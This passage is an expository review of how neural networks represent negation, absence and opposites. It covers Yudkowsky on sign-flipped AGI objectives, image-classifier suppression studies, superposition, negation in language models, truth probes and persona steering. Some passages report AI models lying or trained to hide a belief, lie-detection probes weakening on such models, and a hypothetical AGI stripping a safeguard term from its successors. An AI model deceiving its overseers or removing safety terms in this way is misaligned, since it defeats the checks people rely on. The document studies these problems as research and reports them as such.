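Two years before the GPT-2 bug, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the same kind of error in a far more powerful system. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad abilities that might reshape the world according to its goals. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than everyone dying quickly.

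Suppose that designers wrote down V, an exact measure of everything people value, and built an AGI to maximise it. V would have to rank terrible outcomes as well as good ones. The worst design, an AGI that minimised V, would differ from the best by only one sign. Yudkowsky adds that there is also a danger of extortion, because a system that can identify the outcome with the lowest V has also identified the most effective threat that anyone could make against it.

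One possible fix is to add a decoy term to the AGI's objective that ranks some pointless event, such as writing a particular string of characters on paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the objective's sign then flipped, the AGI would cover the universe with such paper, which would kill everyone but not torment them. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. The AGI would realise that the event was a danger only because its own goals mentioned it, and it would leave the term out of any successor it built. He suggests instead a decoy event that would occasionally happen anyway, with a weight small enough that the AGI doesn't neglect everything else to prevent it.

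He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If it learned from human labels, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label. Reversing its objective could still be fatal, but the objective would not distinguish fates worse than death from death itself.

A shared label helps because, in the formula from the GPT-2 case, exp(−r/β) multiplies two kinds of text with the same score by the same amount, so their ratio stays as it was in the original model. If the reward model had given gloomy and explicit text the same score, and the original GPT-2 had written gloomy text a hundred times as often as explicit text, the reversed model would have kept that ratio. Yudkowsky concedes that the protection is incomplete, because an unlucky error might still lead a system to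 the true V by another route.

He also does not think that the same distance is possible for ordinary catastrophes. He argues that any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Designers have to prevent the error itself in those cases. Outcomes worse than death are a much narrower target, so staying well away from them is more feasible.

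The GPT-2 bug later led readers of an online forum to ask whether such a reversal was more likely than they had assumed. One commenter replied that people would notice such an obvious error early in training and switch the system off. The commenter had made many sign errors, which usually produced a system that learned nothing. The commenter estimated the chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed to be under one in a million. But others pointed out that safeguards regularly fail, that a later update could flip a sign after deployment, and that OpenAI's researchers had slept through the GPT-2 training run.

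These probabilities are personal guesses, and neither side had a count of sign errors. The commenter's experience suggests that most sign errors produce a broken system that nobody writes about, while the rare reversal that still produces fluent output becomes famous. Two published cases are therefore weak evidence of how often reversals happen.

But the estimate was for a system that starts with no knowledge. GPT-2 could already write before the faulty run began, so the reversed objective was applied to a working text generator. With a model like that, developers cannot rely on a sign error to make training fail, so they have to catch the error by checking the output. The OpenAI researchers found it as soon as they looked, but it was very easy to spot because the model was writing explicit text instead of cheerful fiction.

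## Experiments on image classifiers: units that signal absence

In the GPT-2 and drug-design cases, people reversed a score without examining how the network computed it, so those cases don't show whether networks build internal features that signal a concept's absence. Image classifiers make this convenient to test because a researcher can paste something into a photograph and measure how each unit's activation changes.

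Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, carried out what they believe is the first systematic study of this question. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. In symbols,

f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0]),

where f is the unit's activation, x is the rest of the picture, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The definition is causal. A unit that merely happens to have low activation in pictures of dogs doesn't qualify unless the dogs themselves lower it.

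The definition is otherwise broad. A drop of any size counts, and a "concept" can be any family of patterns with the same effect on the unit, whether or not people have a word for it. Almost any unit with a negative weight therefore meets the definition for some pattern. The size of the drops, the patterns that cause them, and their effect on the network's outputs matter more.

### Building a detector for something missing

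A unit can signal the absence of a dog snout if it has a negative weight on a snout detector in the previous layer and a source of positive activation. For example, if the weight is −2 and the unit adds a constant of 1 to its input, it outputs 1 when there is no snout and 0 when the snout detector's activation is 1. Without the positive source, a standard unit would output zero with or without a snout, because its output can't go below zero. The positive source can also be another feature, such as fur, and the unit then signals "fur but no snout".

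This construction is old. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes the logical networks of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which a NOT unit has one input that is always active and another that suppresses it. Units for AND and NOT are enough to compute any logical function. But the paper points out that this proves only that a circuit exists. The circuit may be enormous, and the proof doesn't explain how a brain would learn it. The construction by Hesse and colleagues likewise shows that a network can encode an absence, but not that training leads a network to do so.

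Their biological example is a motion detector in the fruit fly, which subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion. The subtraction lets the fly distinguish simple rightward motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions. The researchers built a small network that performs the same subtraction and applied two standard explanation methods to it. Attribution estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to an output, and the other method finds the patches that activate a unit most. Both revealed the rightward motion but missed the role of leftward motion, which is absent from the inputs that activate the unit most.

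The researchers therefore also looked for the patches that activate a unit least, and calculated attributions for a class on pictures of other classes. Both changes revealed the leftward motion. Neuroscientists have a similar reason to look at both extremes. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) cites evidence that many neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond to one feature and fall below their resting activity for another. It uses computer models of individual neurons to search 1.2 million photographs for those that activate each neuron most and least.

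### Earlier evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already found suppression in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by tracing the weights between its units. Units that detect curves at a particular angle have positive weights from earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves and negative weights from detectors of curves that face the other way. The network also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers before later units combine them into a detector for dog heads facing either way.

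In these circuits, the suppressing feature is close to a true opposite. The suppressing features are closer to the complement in a detector for black-and-white images, which the newsletter Dynamically Typed describes as consisting mostly of negative weights from colour features. Weights are direct evidence of how a network computes something, but researchers selected these few circuits because they could understand them. Hesse and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

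Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a more automatic method to study 512 units in a network trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they marked the parts of pictures where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then searched for the logical formula whose labelled regions best overlapped the marked parts. The formula for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They inspected 128 units by hand and judged 88 meaningful, of which 10 had the form "this AND NOT that".

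"NOT blue" in a formula doesn't show that blue suppresses the unit, because the method measures only overlap. The score is the area shared by the formula and the unit's highly active regions, divided by the area that either covers. Suppose a unit is highly active on 100 pixels and water covers 400, with 80 in common. The score for "water" is 80/420, or 0.19. If 300 of the water pixels are blue and the unit is highly active on only 5 of them, the score for "water AND NOT blue" is 75/125, or 0.6. The score would rise in this way even if the unit responded to the texture of muddy rivers and was indifferent to blue. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a later version of the approach, still calculates AND NOT by comparing labelled regions.

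### A network trained to find a green pixel

To see whether training produces encoded absences, Hesse and colleagues began with a task simple enough that the solution could be read from the network's weights. They generated 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, and added one green pixel to half of the images. They then trained a network with two layers and two outputs to tell the two kinds apart. Training did not always succeed, so they ran it five times and analysed the best result.

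One unit in the first layer responded to green and the other to red and blue. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-and-blue unit and a negative weight from the green one, which is exactly the construction above. The output for "green pixel" had weights with the opposite signs, though not identical sizes. This is roughly as expected, since training pushes the two outputs in opposite directions.

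As a result, red pixels lowered the output for "green pixel". The network had encoded their absence, although the number of red pixels had the same distribution in both kinds of image and so carried no information about the answer.

This probably happens because the researchers gave the network no constants to add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red-and-blue unit always outputs 1, and the green unit outputs 1 if there is a green pixel and 0 if there isn't. The "no green" output could then be 1 − 3 × green, and the "green" output −1 + 3 × green. Without a green pixel, "no green" is 1 and "green" is −1. With one, they are −2 and 2. The red and blue pixels supply the 1 and the −1 that the network could not store as constants. A network can therefore encode an absence because of how it is built, so finding such an encoding does not prove that the missing thing matters to the task.

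### Pasting patches into photographs

The main experiment used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into pieces and exchanges information among them.

For each unit in the last layer before the classifier's output, the researchers found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph. The patch was either random, one of the eight that activated the unit least, or one of those that activated it most. The table gives the mean activation over all units.

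| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch made little difference, while a least-activating patch removed most of the activation. Both kinds of patch cover part of the picture and leave visible edges, so neither the covering nor the edges can explain the gap. Larger patches had a larger effect. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, VGG19's mean activation fell to −0.38 for least-activating patches, compared with 2.41 for random ones.

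The transformer result is weaker. The model's main summary unit barely reacted to small patches, so the researchers recorded the lowest activation anywhere in the image instead of the average. Even the most-activating patches slightly lowered this minimum, which makes the drop from −0.18 to −0.24 harder to interpret.

The same experiment tested the logical formulas. When the researchers pasted in patches showing the concept after "NOT", the mean for VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same units. For ResNet-50, both figures were 0.15. On average, the concepts that the formulas exclude did not suppress the units.

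Hesse and colleagues report a statistically significant effect in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16, and conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had selected the patches for producing low activation, and a search through a whole image collection will find something that suppresses nearly any unit. The size of the drop in activation is more informative, and in ResNet-50 it varied with depth. The least-activating patches cut activation to between a fifth and a third of the random-patch level in the first and last blocks, but only from 0.45 to 0.38 and from 0.24 to 0.18 in the two middle blocks.

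A drop in one unit may not change the network's answer, so the researchers tested this with photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For each photograph, they found the most important unit and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal's face is also positive evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches to lower activations but not raise any, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This smaller difference is a better measure of the effect of suppression alone, though it may be an underestimate because they chose the patches using only one unit per photograph.

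### Absence of a rival breed

To find which concepts suppress a unit, Hesse and colleagues took a sample of units that were important to a particular class and compared the most-activating patches from that class with the least-activating patches from all classes. They repeatedly found units that responded to features of one animal and were suppressed by features of a close relative. One unit, for example, responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by Leonbergers, another dog breed.

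This fits the mathematics of contrast classes. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so evidence against the most similar class is useful. But the finding is qualitative. The researchers show three units and don't report how many of the units they examined fit the pattern. For each unit, they chose three of the eight least-activating patches by hand to make the pictures easier to interpret. For two of the units, the full set of eight contains several unrelated concepts. The researchers argue that the pattern recurs too often to be chance, which is plausible, but they did not test it against a random pairing of classes.

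Even if the pattern is general, a unit suppressed by Leonbergers represents the absence of one competing class, not everything that isn't a Border Collie. A photograph of a bus might leave it unaffected. Nor is a Leonberger the opposite of a Border Collie. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim about features, in which networks build detectors for the absence of particular things in the contrast class. The researchers studied only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

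Pasting a patch also only approximates the definition, which requires the rest of the picture to stay the same, because a patch always covers something and may bring in more than one concept. The researchers checked the approximation in two cases where they knew which concept to add. In the green-pixel network, adding a green pixel directly and pasting in a patch both lowered the "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11. In a network for skin images, adding the concept directly lowered the relevant output from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting a patch lowered it to −0.98. Pasting a patch therefore moved the output in the right direction in both cases but exaggerated the change in the second.

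### When removing one half leaves the other

The last experiment by Hesse and colleagues bears most directly on removal. It used a public collection of photographs of skin lesions, in which some pictures of benign lesions also show a colourful patch. A network can use the patch as a shortcut instead of learning what a malignant lesion looks like. The researchers exaggerated the problem by adding a patch to every benign picture in their training set and to none of the malignant ones. They then fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on 1,168 of these pictures.

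A known remedy adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty grows with the patch's contribution to the output for the correct class, which attribution estimates for each training picture. Since only benign pictures had patches, this discouraged the network from treating a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The researchers compared this penalty with one that also counted the patch's contribution to the "malignant" output. The table gives the share of test pictures each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

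| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Average on inverted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on presence | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The inverted data have patches on the malignant pictures and none on the benign ones. Without a penalty, the network mostly looked for the patch. The standard penalty only partly fixed this. Accuracy on test pictures without patches rose from 0.51 to 0.77, close to the 0.81 of a network trained without the shortcut, but the network still classified most malignant lesions with a patch as benign. It had largely stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used the patch's absence as evidence for "malignant". Accuracy on the inverted data rose from 0.41 to 0.59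 only when the researchers penalised both uses.

Because the network has two outputs, a patch can change the answer by raising the "benign" logit or by lowering the "malignant" one. The standard penalty covers only the first route. With a single logit, as in the toxicity filter, one penalty would cover both.

Hesse and colleagues' double penalty reduced the bias but did not remove all of it. They conclude that it removed the bias, because accuracy on pictures without patches reached 0.81. But in the inverted data, adding a patch to malignant pictures still cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.17 under the standard penalty. The advantage of the double penalty also varied. When only half of the training pictures followed the biased pattern, accuracy on inverted data was 0.46 with the standard penalty and 0.64 with the double penalty. For a vision transformer,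 the figures were 0.56 and 0.60.

The experiment shows that a network can retain one side of a learned contrast after the other is removed, and that a test can easily miss this. On pictures without patches, the standard penalty appeared to work nearly perfectly. The remaining dependence became obvious only when the researchers put the patch where it had never appeared during training. The comparison with removal isn't exact, however, because the penalties were active throughout fine-tuning. They limited what the network learned about the patch rather than removing something it had already learned.

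### Two features on one line

The opposite problem can arise when two features share a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero most of the time. A network that must store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number h can use

h = x₁ − x₂.

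It then reconstructs x₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise, and x₂ as −h when h is negative and as 0 otherwise. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, h is 0.8. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.5, h is −0.5. The network recovers both values exactly in each case. Adding the features would work much worse, because the network would reconstruct 0.8 of either one as 0.8 of both. Subtracting them fails when both are present. For example, if each is 1, h is 0 and the network reconstructs neither.

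Opposed pairs are therefore a good way to save space when features rarely occur together, and the trained networks used them over a wide range of conditions. When the researchers generated features that never occurred together, the networks placed them in opposite directions, where one might also expect to find true opposites such as hostile and friendly. But the networks also paired features that were statistically independent. Two features at opposite ends of a line may thus be unrelated in meaning, so a researcher who finds a direction for toxicity cannot assume that its negative end stands for kindness.

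Opposed pairs can also cause errors in the tools researchers use to list a network's features. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into many units, each of which should ideally match one feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on a toy network with opposed pairs. One of its units was active on every sample of one feature and lay almost exactly along that feature's direction. Because the score ignored the sign, the same unit also counted as the best match for the opposed feature, even though it was never active when that feature was present and switching it off had no effect on that feature. Both features were therefore listed as recovered, although the autoencoder had a working detector for only one.

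In the skin-lesion experiment, the researchers removed too little because the contrast was spread over two outputs. With an opposed pair, removing the shared direction by setting h to zero would erase both x₁ and x₂, even if only one was the target. Cutting off only the positive values of h erases x₁ and leaves x₂ intact. Proofs about erasing a concept from activations, covered in a later section, must account for this kind of overlap. It is uncertain how often the overlap occurs in practice, since Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

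## Experiments on language models: negation and opposite directions

The toy networks in the previous section often stored unrelated features at opposite ends of one line. Language models allow a test with concepts that are actually opposed, because English can negate a statement with the word "not". If a model stores "amphibian" as a vector, it could store "not an amphibian" as the same vector with its sign reversed, or as a separate vector that stands for, say, mammals and birds.

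### When "not" fails to change the answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 162 questions into four templates each to make 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the right answer is "frog". The second prompt replaces "indeed" with "not", and the right answer is "dog". The researchers ran the pairs on six open models with about seven billion weights each, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions.

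They counted the model as correct on a prompt if the right answer had a higher logit than the other answer. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs of prompts in which changing "indeed" to "not" shifted the logits towards "dog" at all. If the logit for "frog" is higher than the logit for "dog" by 6 in the positive prompt and by 1 in the negated one, the model gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair still counts towards sensitivity. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the result of an intervention described below.

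| Model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts even the smallest shift. But the shifts were not random. When the researchers replaced the two answers with arbitrary words, fewer than 1 in 500 choices of words produced as large an average shift.

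Given the high sensitivity, an accuracy of about 50% suggests that one process in the model handles "not" correctly and another works against it, rather than that the model is guessing. To find the second process, Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of the models. These models keep one activation vector for each word or piece of a word. In every layer, attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network then processes each position separately. The researchers restricted attention in the chosen layers so that a position could draw only on itself and on an empty marker at the start of the text. The final position already placed 64% to 80% of its attention there, so the restriction is fairly mild.

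Disabling attention from a layer in the second half of the network onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best starting layer for each model. The gain still shows that late attention was promoting "frog" even after "not". This behaviour seems to develop early in training. Across saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off.

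*Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) studies the same failure by examining models' answers. It uses the term "negation blindness" for cases where a model answers a question correctly but fails on the negated version. The error rates may not apply to much larger models, since *Negation* (2025) reports that models may handle negation better as they get larger.

### Suppressing "amphibian" or constructing "not an amphibian"

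Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model could answer the negated prompt correctly. Under the suppression hypothesis, it raises the logits of words for animals in general and lowers those of words for amphibians, much as a unit in an image classifier becomes less active when a particular thing is present. Under the construction hypothesis, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the logits of words such as "dog".

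By the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a probe reading the activations at the word "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether "not" had come before it. Plots of these activations suggest that the models add roughly the same "not" vector to whatever word follows, which is different from reversing the sign of the "amphibian" vector. The added vector can't produce the answer alone, because it is the same for amphibians, gases and places in Asia. Some later step has to combine it with the negated word.

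Two interventions pointed to the middle of the network as the location of that step. In the first, called patching, the researchers recorded attention's output at the final position during the positive prompt, inserted it into the run on the negated prompt a few layers at a time, and checked whether the answer flipped from "dog" to "frog". In the second, they disabled attention in a sliding window of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 raised it.

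To see what attention contributed there, they multiplied its output by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits. This gives the words that the output would promote or demote if it went straight to the end of the network. For "not gas", the promoted words included "solid". For "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean", "inland". Another language model then checked the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers and found at least one word related to "not Y" in more than 80% of prompts. When it checked the most demoted words in the same way, it found at least one related to Y itself in more than 30% of prompts.

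The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is the more prominent. The 80% figure is probably too high, because each prompt had 90 chances to produce a match and the standard for a match was loose. For example, the labelling instructions accepted "Remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable". Comparing the two figures is fairer, since both came from the same procedure. But both figures count how often related words appear, which doesn't measure how much each mechanism contributes to the final answer.

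There is less evidence from later layers. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 prompts with sparse autoencoders and found interpretable units that promote the right kind of answer in 8 of them. One unit promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a prompt about operating systems that are not open source.

"Solid" and "America" are likely alternatives to "gas" and "Asia" of the kind that the rest of the prompt asks for, so they resemble a contrast class that the model assembles from context. The models don't construct the reverse of Y, since America is not the opposite of Asia, or its complement, since the complement of "gas" includes unrelated things such as days of the week. The study covers only explicit words such as "not" and "cannot", so negation in words like "unhappy" or "seldom" may work differently.

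### Learned maps from "buy" to "not buy"

If negation were a reversal, the same operation should turn an affirmative activation into a negated one and, applied again, turn it back. In *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) looked for such an operation in BERT-large, an older language model that fills in missing words. They took sentence pairs such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car", and recorded the 1,024 activations at the verb. They trained one small network, the Negator, to turn the affirmative verb's activations into the negated verb's, and another, the Affirmator, to do the opposite. Each network was trained on 11,708 pairs and tested on 2,927 pairs with different verbs.

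BERT's most likely word stayed the same in 81.5% of cases when the Negator's output replaced the real activations of a negated verb. The figure for the Affirmator was 83.9%. A probe trained on real activations classified 99.9% of both networks' outputs as having the intended polarity (negated or affirmative).

But the two networks also damaged the rest of the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The real affirmative and negated activations of a verb had an average similarity of 0.96, while the Negator's output had a similarity of only 0.79 to its target, so leaving the activations unchanged would have come closer to the target. Polarity is a small part of what BERT stores at a verb, and the Negator's errors in the rest were larger than the change it was supposed to make.

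Each network pushed activations towards one polarity, whatever their starting point, so neither was its own inverse. When the researchers applied the Negator to verbs that were already negated, the probe classified 99.9% of the results as negated, although a true reversal would have made them affirmative. The Affirmator likewise left 99.8% of affirmative verbs affirmative. This is a limited test of whether a reversal exists, because each network had trained on inputs of only one polarity. Training a single network on pairs in both directions would test it more directly.

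Kletz and colleagues say that the two networks approximately undo each other, so that applying the Negator and then the Affirmator gives back the original. They cite the probe's accuracies after a single application, which show that the polarity changes but don't show that the rest of the original activation returns. An attempt to calculate an exact inverse of the Negator failed because in every run at least one of its weight matrices mapped different inputs to the same output.

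They also applied the Negator repeatedly, to see whether a stronger "not" would improve BERT's answers. For "A beagle is not a type of", BERT's top word was "dog", with a probability of 0.83. One application lowered this to 0.72, and after five the top word was "person". On the problem set with the highest error rate, from the T-REx collection, BERT originally completed 57.7% of negated sentences with the answer to the affirmative version. This fell to 54.5% after one application and 19.8% after five. By then many completions were unnatural, such as "Birds cannot property", so pushing further in the direction of negation removed wrong answers partly by making BERT's completions worse in general.

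### One direction for truth, or two

Truth is a favourable case for the idea that a concept and its opposite are two ends of a single line. A clear factual statement that isn't true is false, so the negation and the opposite are the same. Several groups have trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, partly in the hope of detecting when a model lies.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that such a probe can fail on negated statements. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b using affirmative statements on several subjects. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly. When the researchers negated these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to 37–41%. Adding the affirmative science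 statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53–60%.

An accuracy of 37% is worse than chance, so the probe had learned something that tends to give the wrong answer when a statement contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but isn't truth itself. That feature could be whether the parts of a statement commonly occur together, as "Earth" and "orbit the sun" do with or without "not".

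*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that a city is in a certain country, but −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned France the highest probability of any country.

They also plotted the activations of true and false statements and compared the directions that separate true from false for statements and their opposites. The relation between these directions varied with the layer and the size of the model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in the middle layers and aligned in later ones. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that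 it is smaller, the directions were opposite in the 13-billion-weight model but the same in the 70-billion-weight model.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained these patterns with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation vector a of a statement on some topic as

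a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the topic's average activation. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P depends on polarity. It points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The cross terms cancel in the dot product of these two vectors, leaving |t_G|² − |t_P|². The vectors therefore point in broadly the same direction if t_G is longer than t_P, are at right angles if the lengths are equal, and point in broadly opposite directions if t_P is longer. For example, if t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), affirmative statements separate along (1, 2) and negated ones along (1, −2). The dot product is −3, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend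 to label true negated statements false and false ones true. If t_G starts out shorter than t_P and becomes longer over successive layers, the two directions go from opposed to perpendicular to aligned, as Marks and Tegmark saw.

Bürger and colleagues tested the account on LLaMA3-8B with about 45,000 statements. True and false statements separated along t_G with an AUC of 0.98, whether they were affirmative or negated. The AUC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found no clear third direction when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or". They found a similar two-dimensional pattern in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B.

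Removing t_G and t_P does not erase all of a model's information about truth. After the researchers projected both directions out of the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. It used features specific to that topic and failed on other topics.

A truth probe that includes t_G also did well on text other than simple statements. Bürger and colleagues put LLaMA3-8B into role-playing scenarios, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and sorted its replies by hand. Their probe distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The test is small and leaves out ambiguous replies.

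Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two activation probes and two other detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and found that all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite, however, both probes were much less accurate. The only detector that remained strong was a judge that read the models' written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs. A direction that separates true from false statements in ordinary text may therefore fail when training has changed how a model lies.

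### Adding and subtracting the truth direction

Besides probing the models, Marks and Tegmark steered them. They had LLaMA-2 label statements about the meaning of Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a truth direction to the model's activations on false statements, or subtracted it from the activations on true ones. In the table, 0 means that this had no effect. A 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

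| Source of the direction | 13B, added to false | 13B, subtracted from true | 70B, added to false | 70B, subtracted from true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions in the top row are the mean activation of true statements minus the mean activation of false ones. For truth, the two ends of one direction work as opposites, since adding and subtracting the same vector moved the answers opposite ways. This happened even though the vector came from statements about cities and the test was about Spanish.

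A direction's accuracy as a probe predicted this effect poorly. On the Spanish statements, the two methods based on cities classified about equally well, but in the 13-billion-weight model the direction from logistic regression had at most about half the effect of the other. The bottom row shows that a successful intervention does not prove that the vector represents what its label suggests. Its direction came from text that was not factual and differed only in how likely the last word was, yet it changed many answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements in the Spanish test were also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95.

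### Less of a trait, or its opposite

Unlike truth, most traits have a neutral middle. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for such traits in 2025, building on an earlier steering method called contrastive activation addition. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that takes a description of a trait in ordinary language and collects activations with and without the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Steering with a positive multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and a negative multiple suppresses it.

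Adding a vector can strongly affect what a model writes. In one example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a model continued a neutral sentence about a person who discovers a flaw in a system. When a vector for evil was added, the model wrote that the person decided to use the flaw to wreak havoc on the world. The passage scored 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence. It was one of several examples sorted by such scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

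Subtraction is harder to interpret, because suppressing evil may not produce kindness. Suppose that ordinary replies average 0 along some line and evil ones average 1, so that the vector has length 1. Subtracting it from an evil reply gives 0, the average for ordinary replies. Subtracting it from an ordinary reply gives −1, which could correspond to kindness, a bland refusal or activations that normal text never produces. If the researchers had contrasted evil replies with kind ones, the vector would run from kind to evil, and subtracting it would be much more likely to produce kindness. Dathathri and colleagues could steer GPT-2 towards both praise and complaint because film reviews supply examples of both.

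The textbook also describes a study of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions such as extraversion, which extracted a separate vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all. Having separate vectors doesn't settle whether the two ends lie on one line. If the vector for extraversion is the extraverted average minus the introverted one, and the vector for introversion is calculated the other way round, they are exact opposites by arithmetic, whatever the model has learned. A proper test would be to calculate both vectors against the same neutral replies and measure the angle between them, then subtract one vector from neutral replies and have judges rate the results for both the absence of the original trait and the presence of the opposite one. The evidence described here supports the claim that subtracting a vector reduces a trait, but doesn't establish that it produces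 the opposite trait.

A steering vector that works may not be the only one that does. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable, a statistical term meaning that the observations are consistent with more than one answer. The paper also describes models in which the standard contrast fails to recover a vector for evil, although the trait appears as an ordinary persona direction in another model.

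### Where the directions come from

Probing and steering can show what a direction encodes and what effect it has, but not how it arose. Training the probe cannot have created the direction, because the model's weights stay fixed while the probe learns. BERT was trained to predict missing words and the LLaMA base models to predict the next word; none of them was trained to classify truth or negation.

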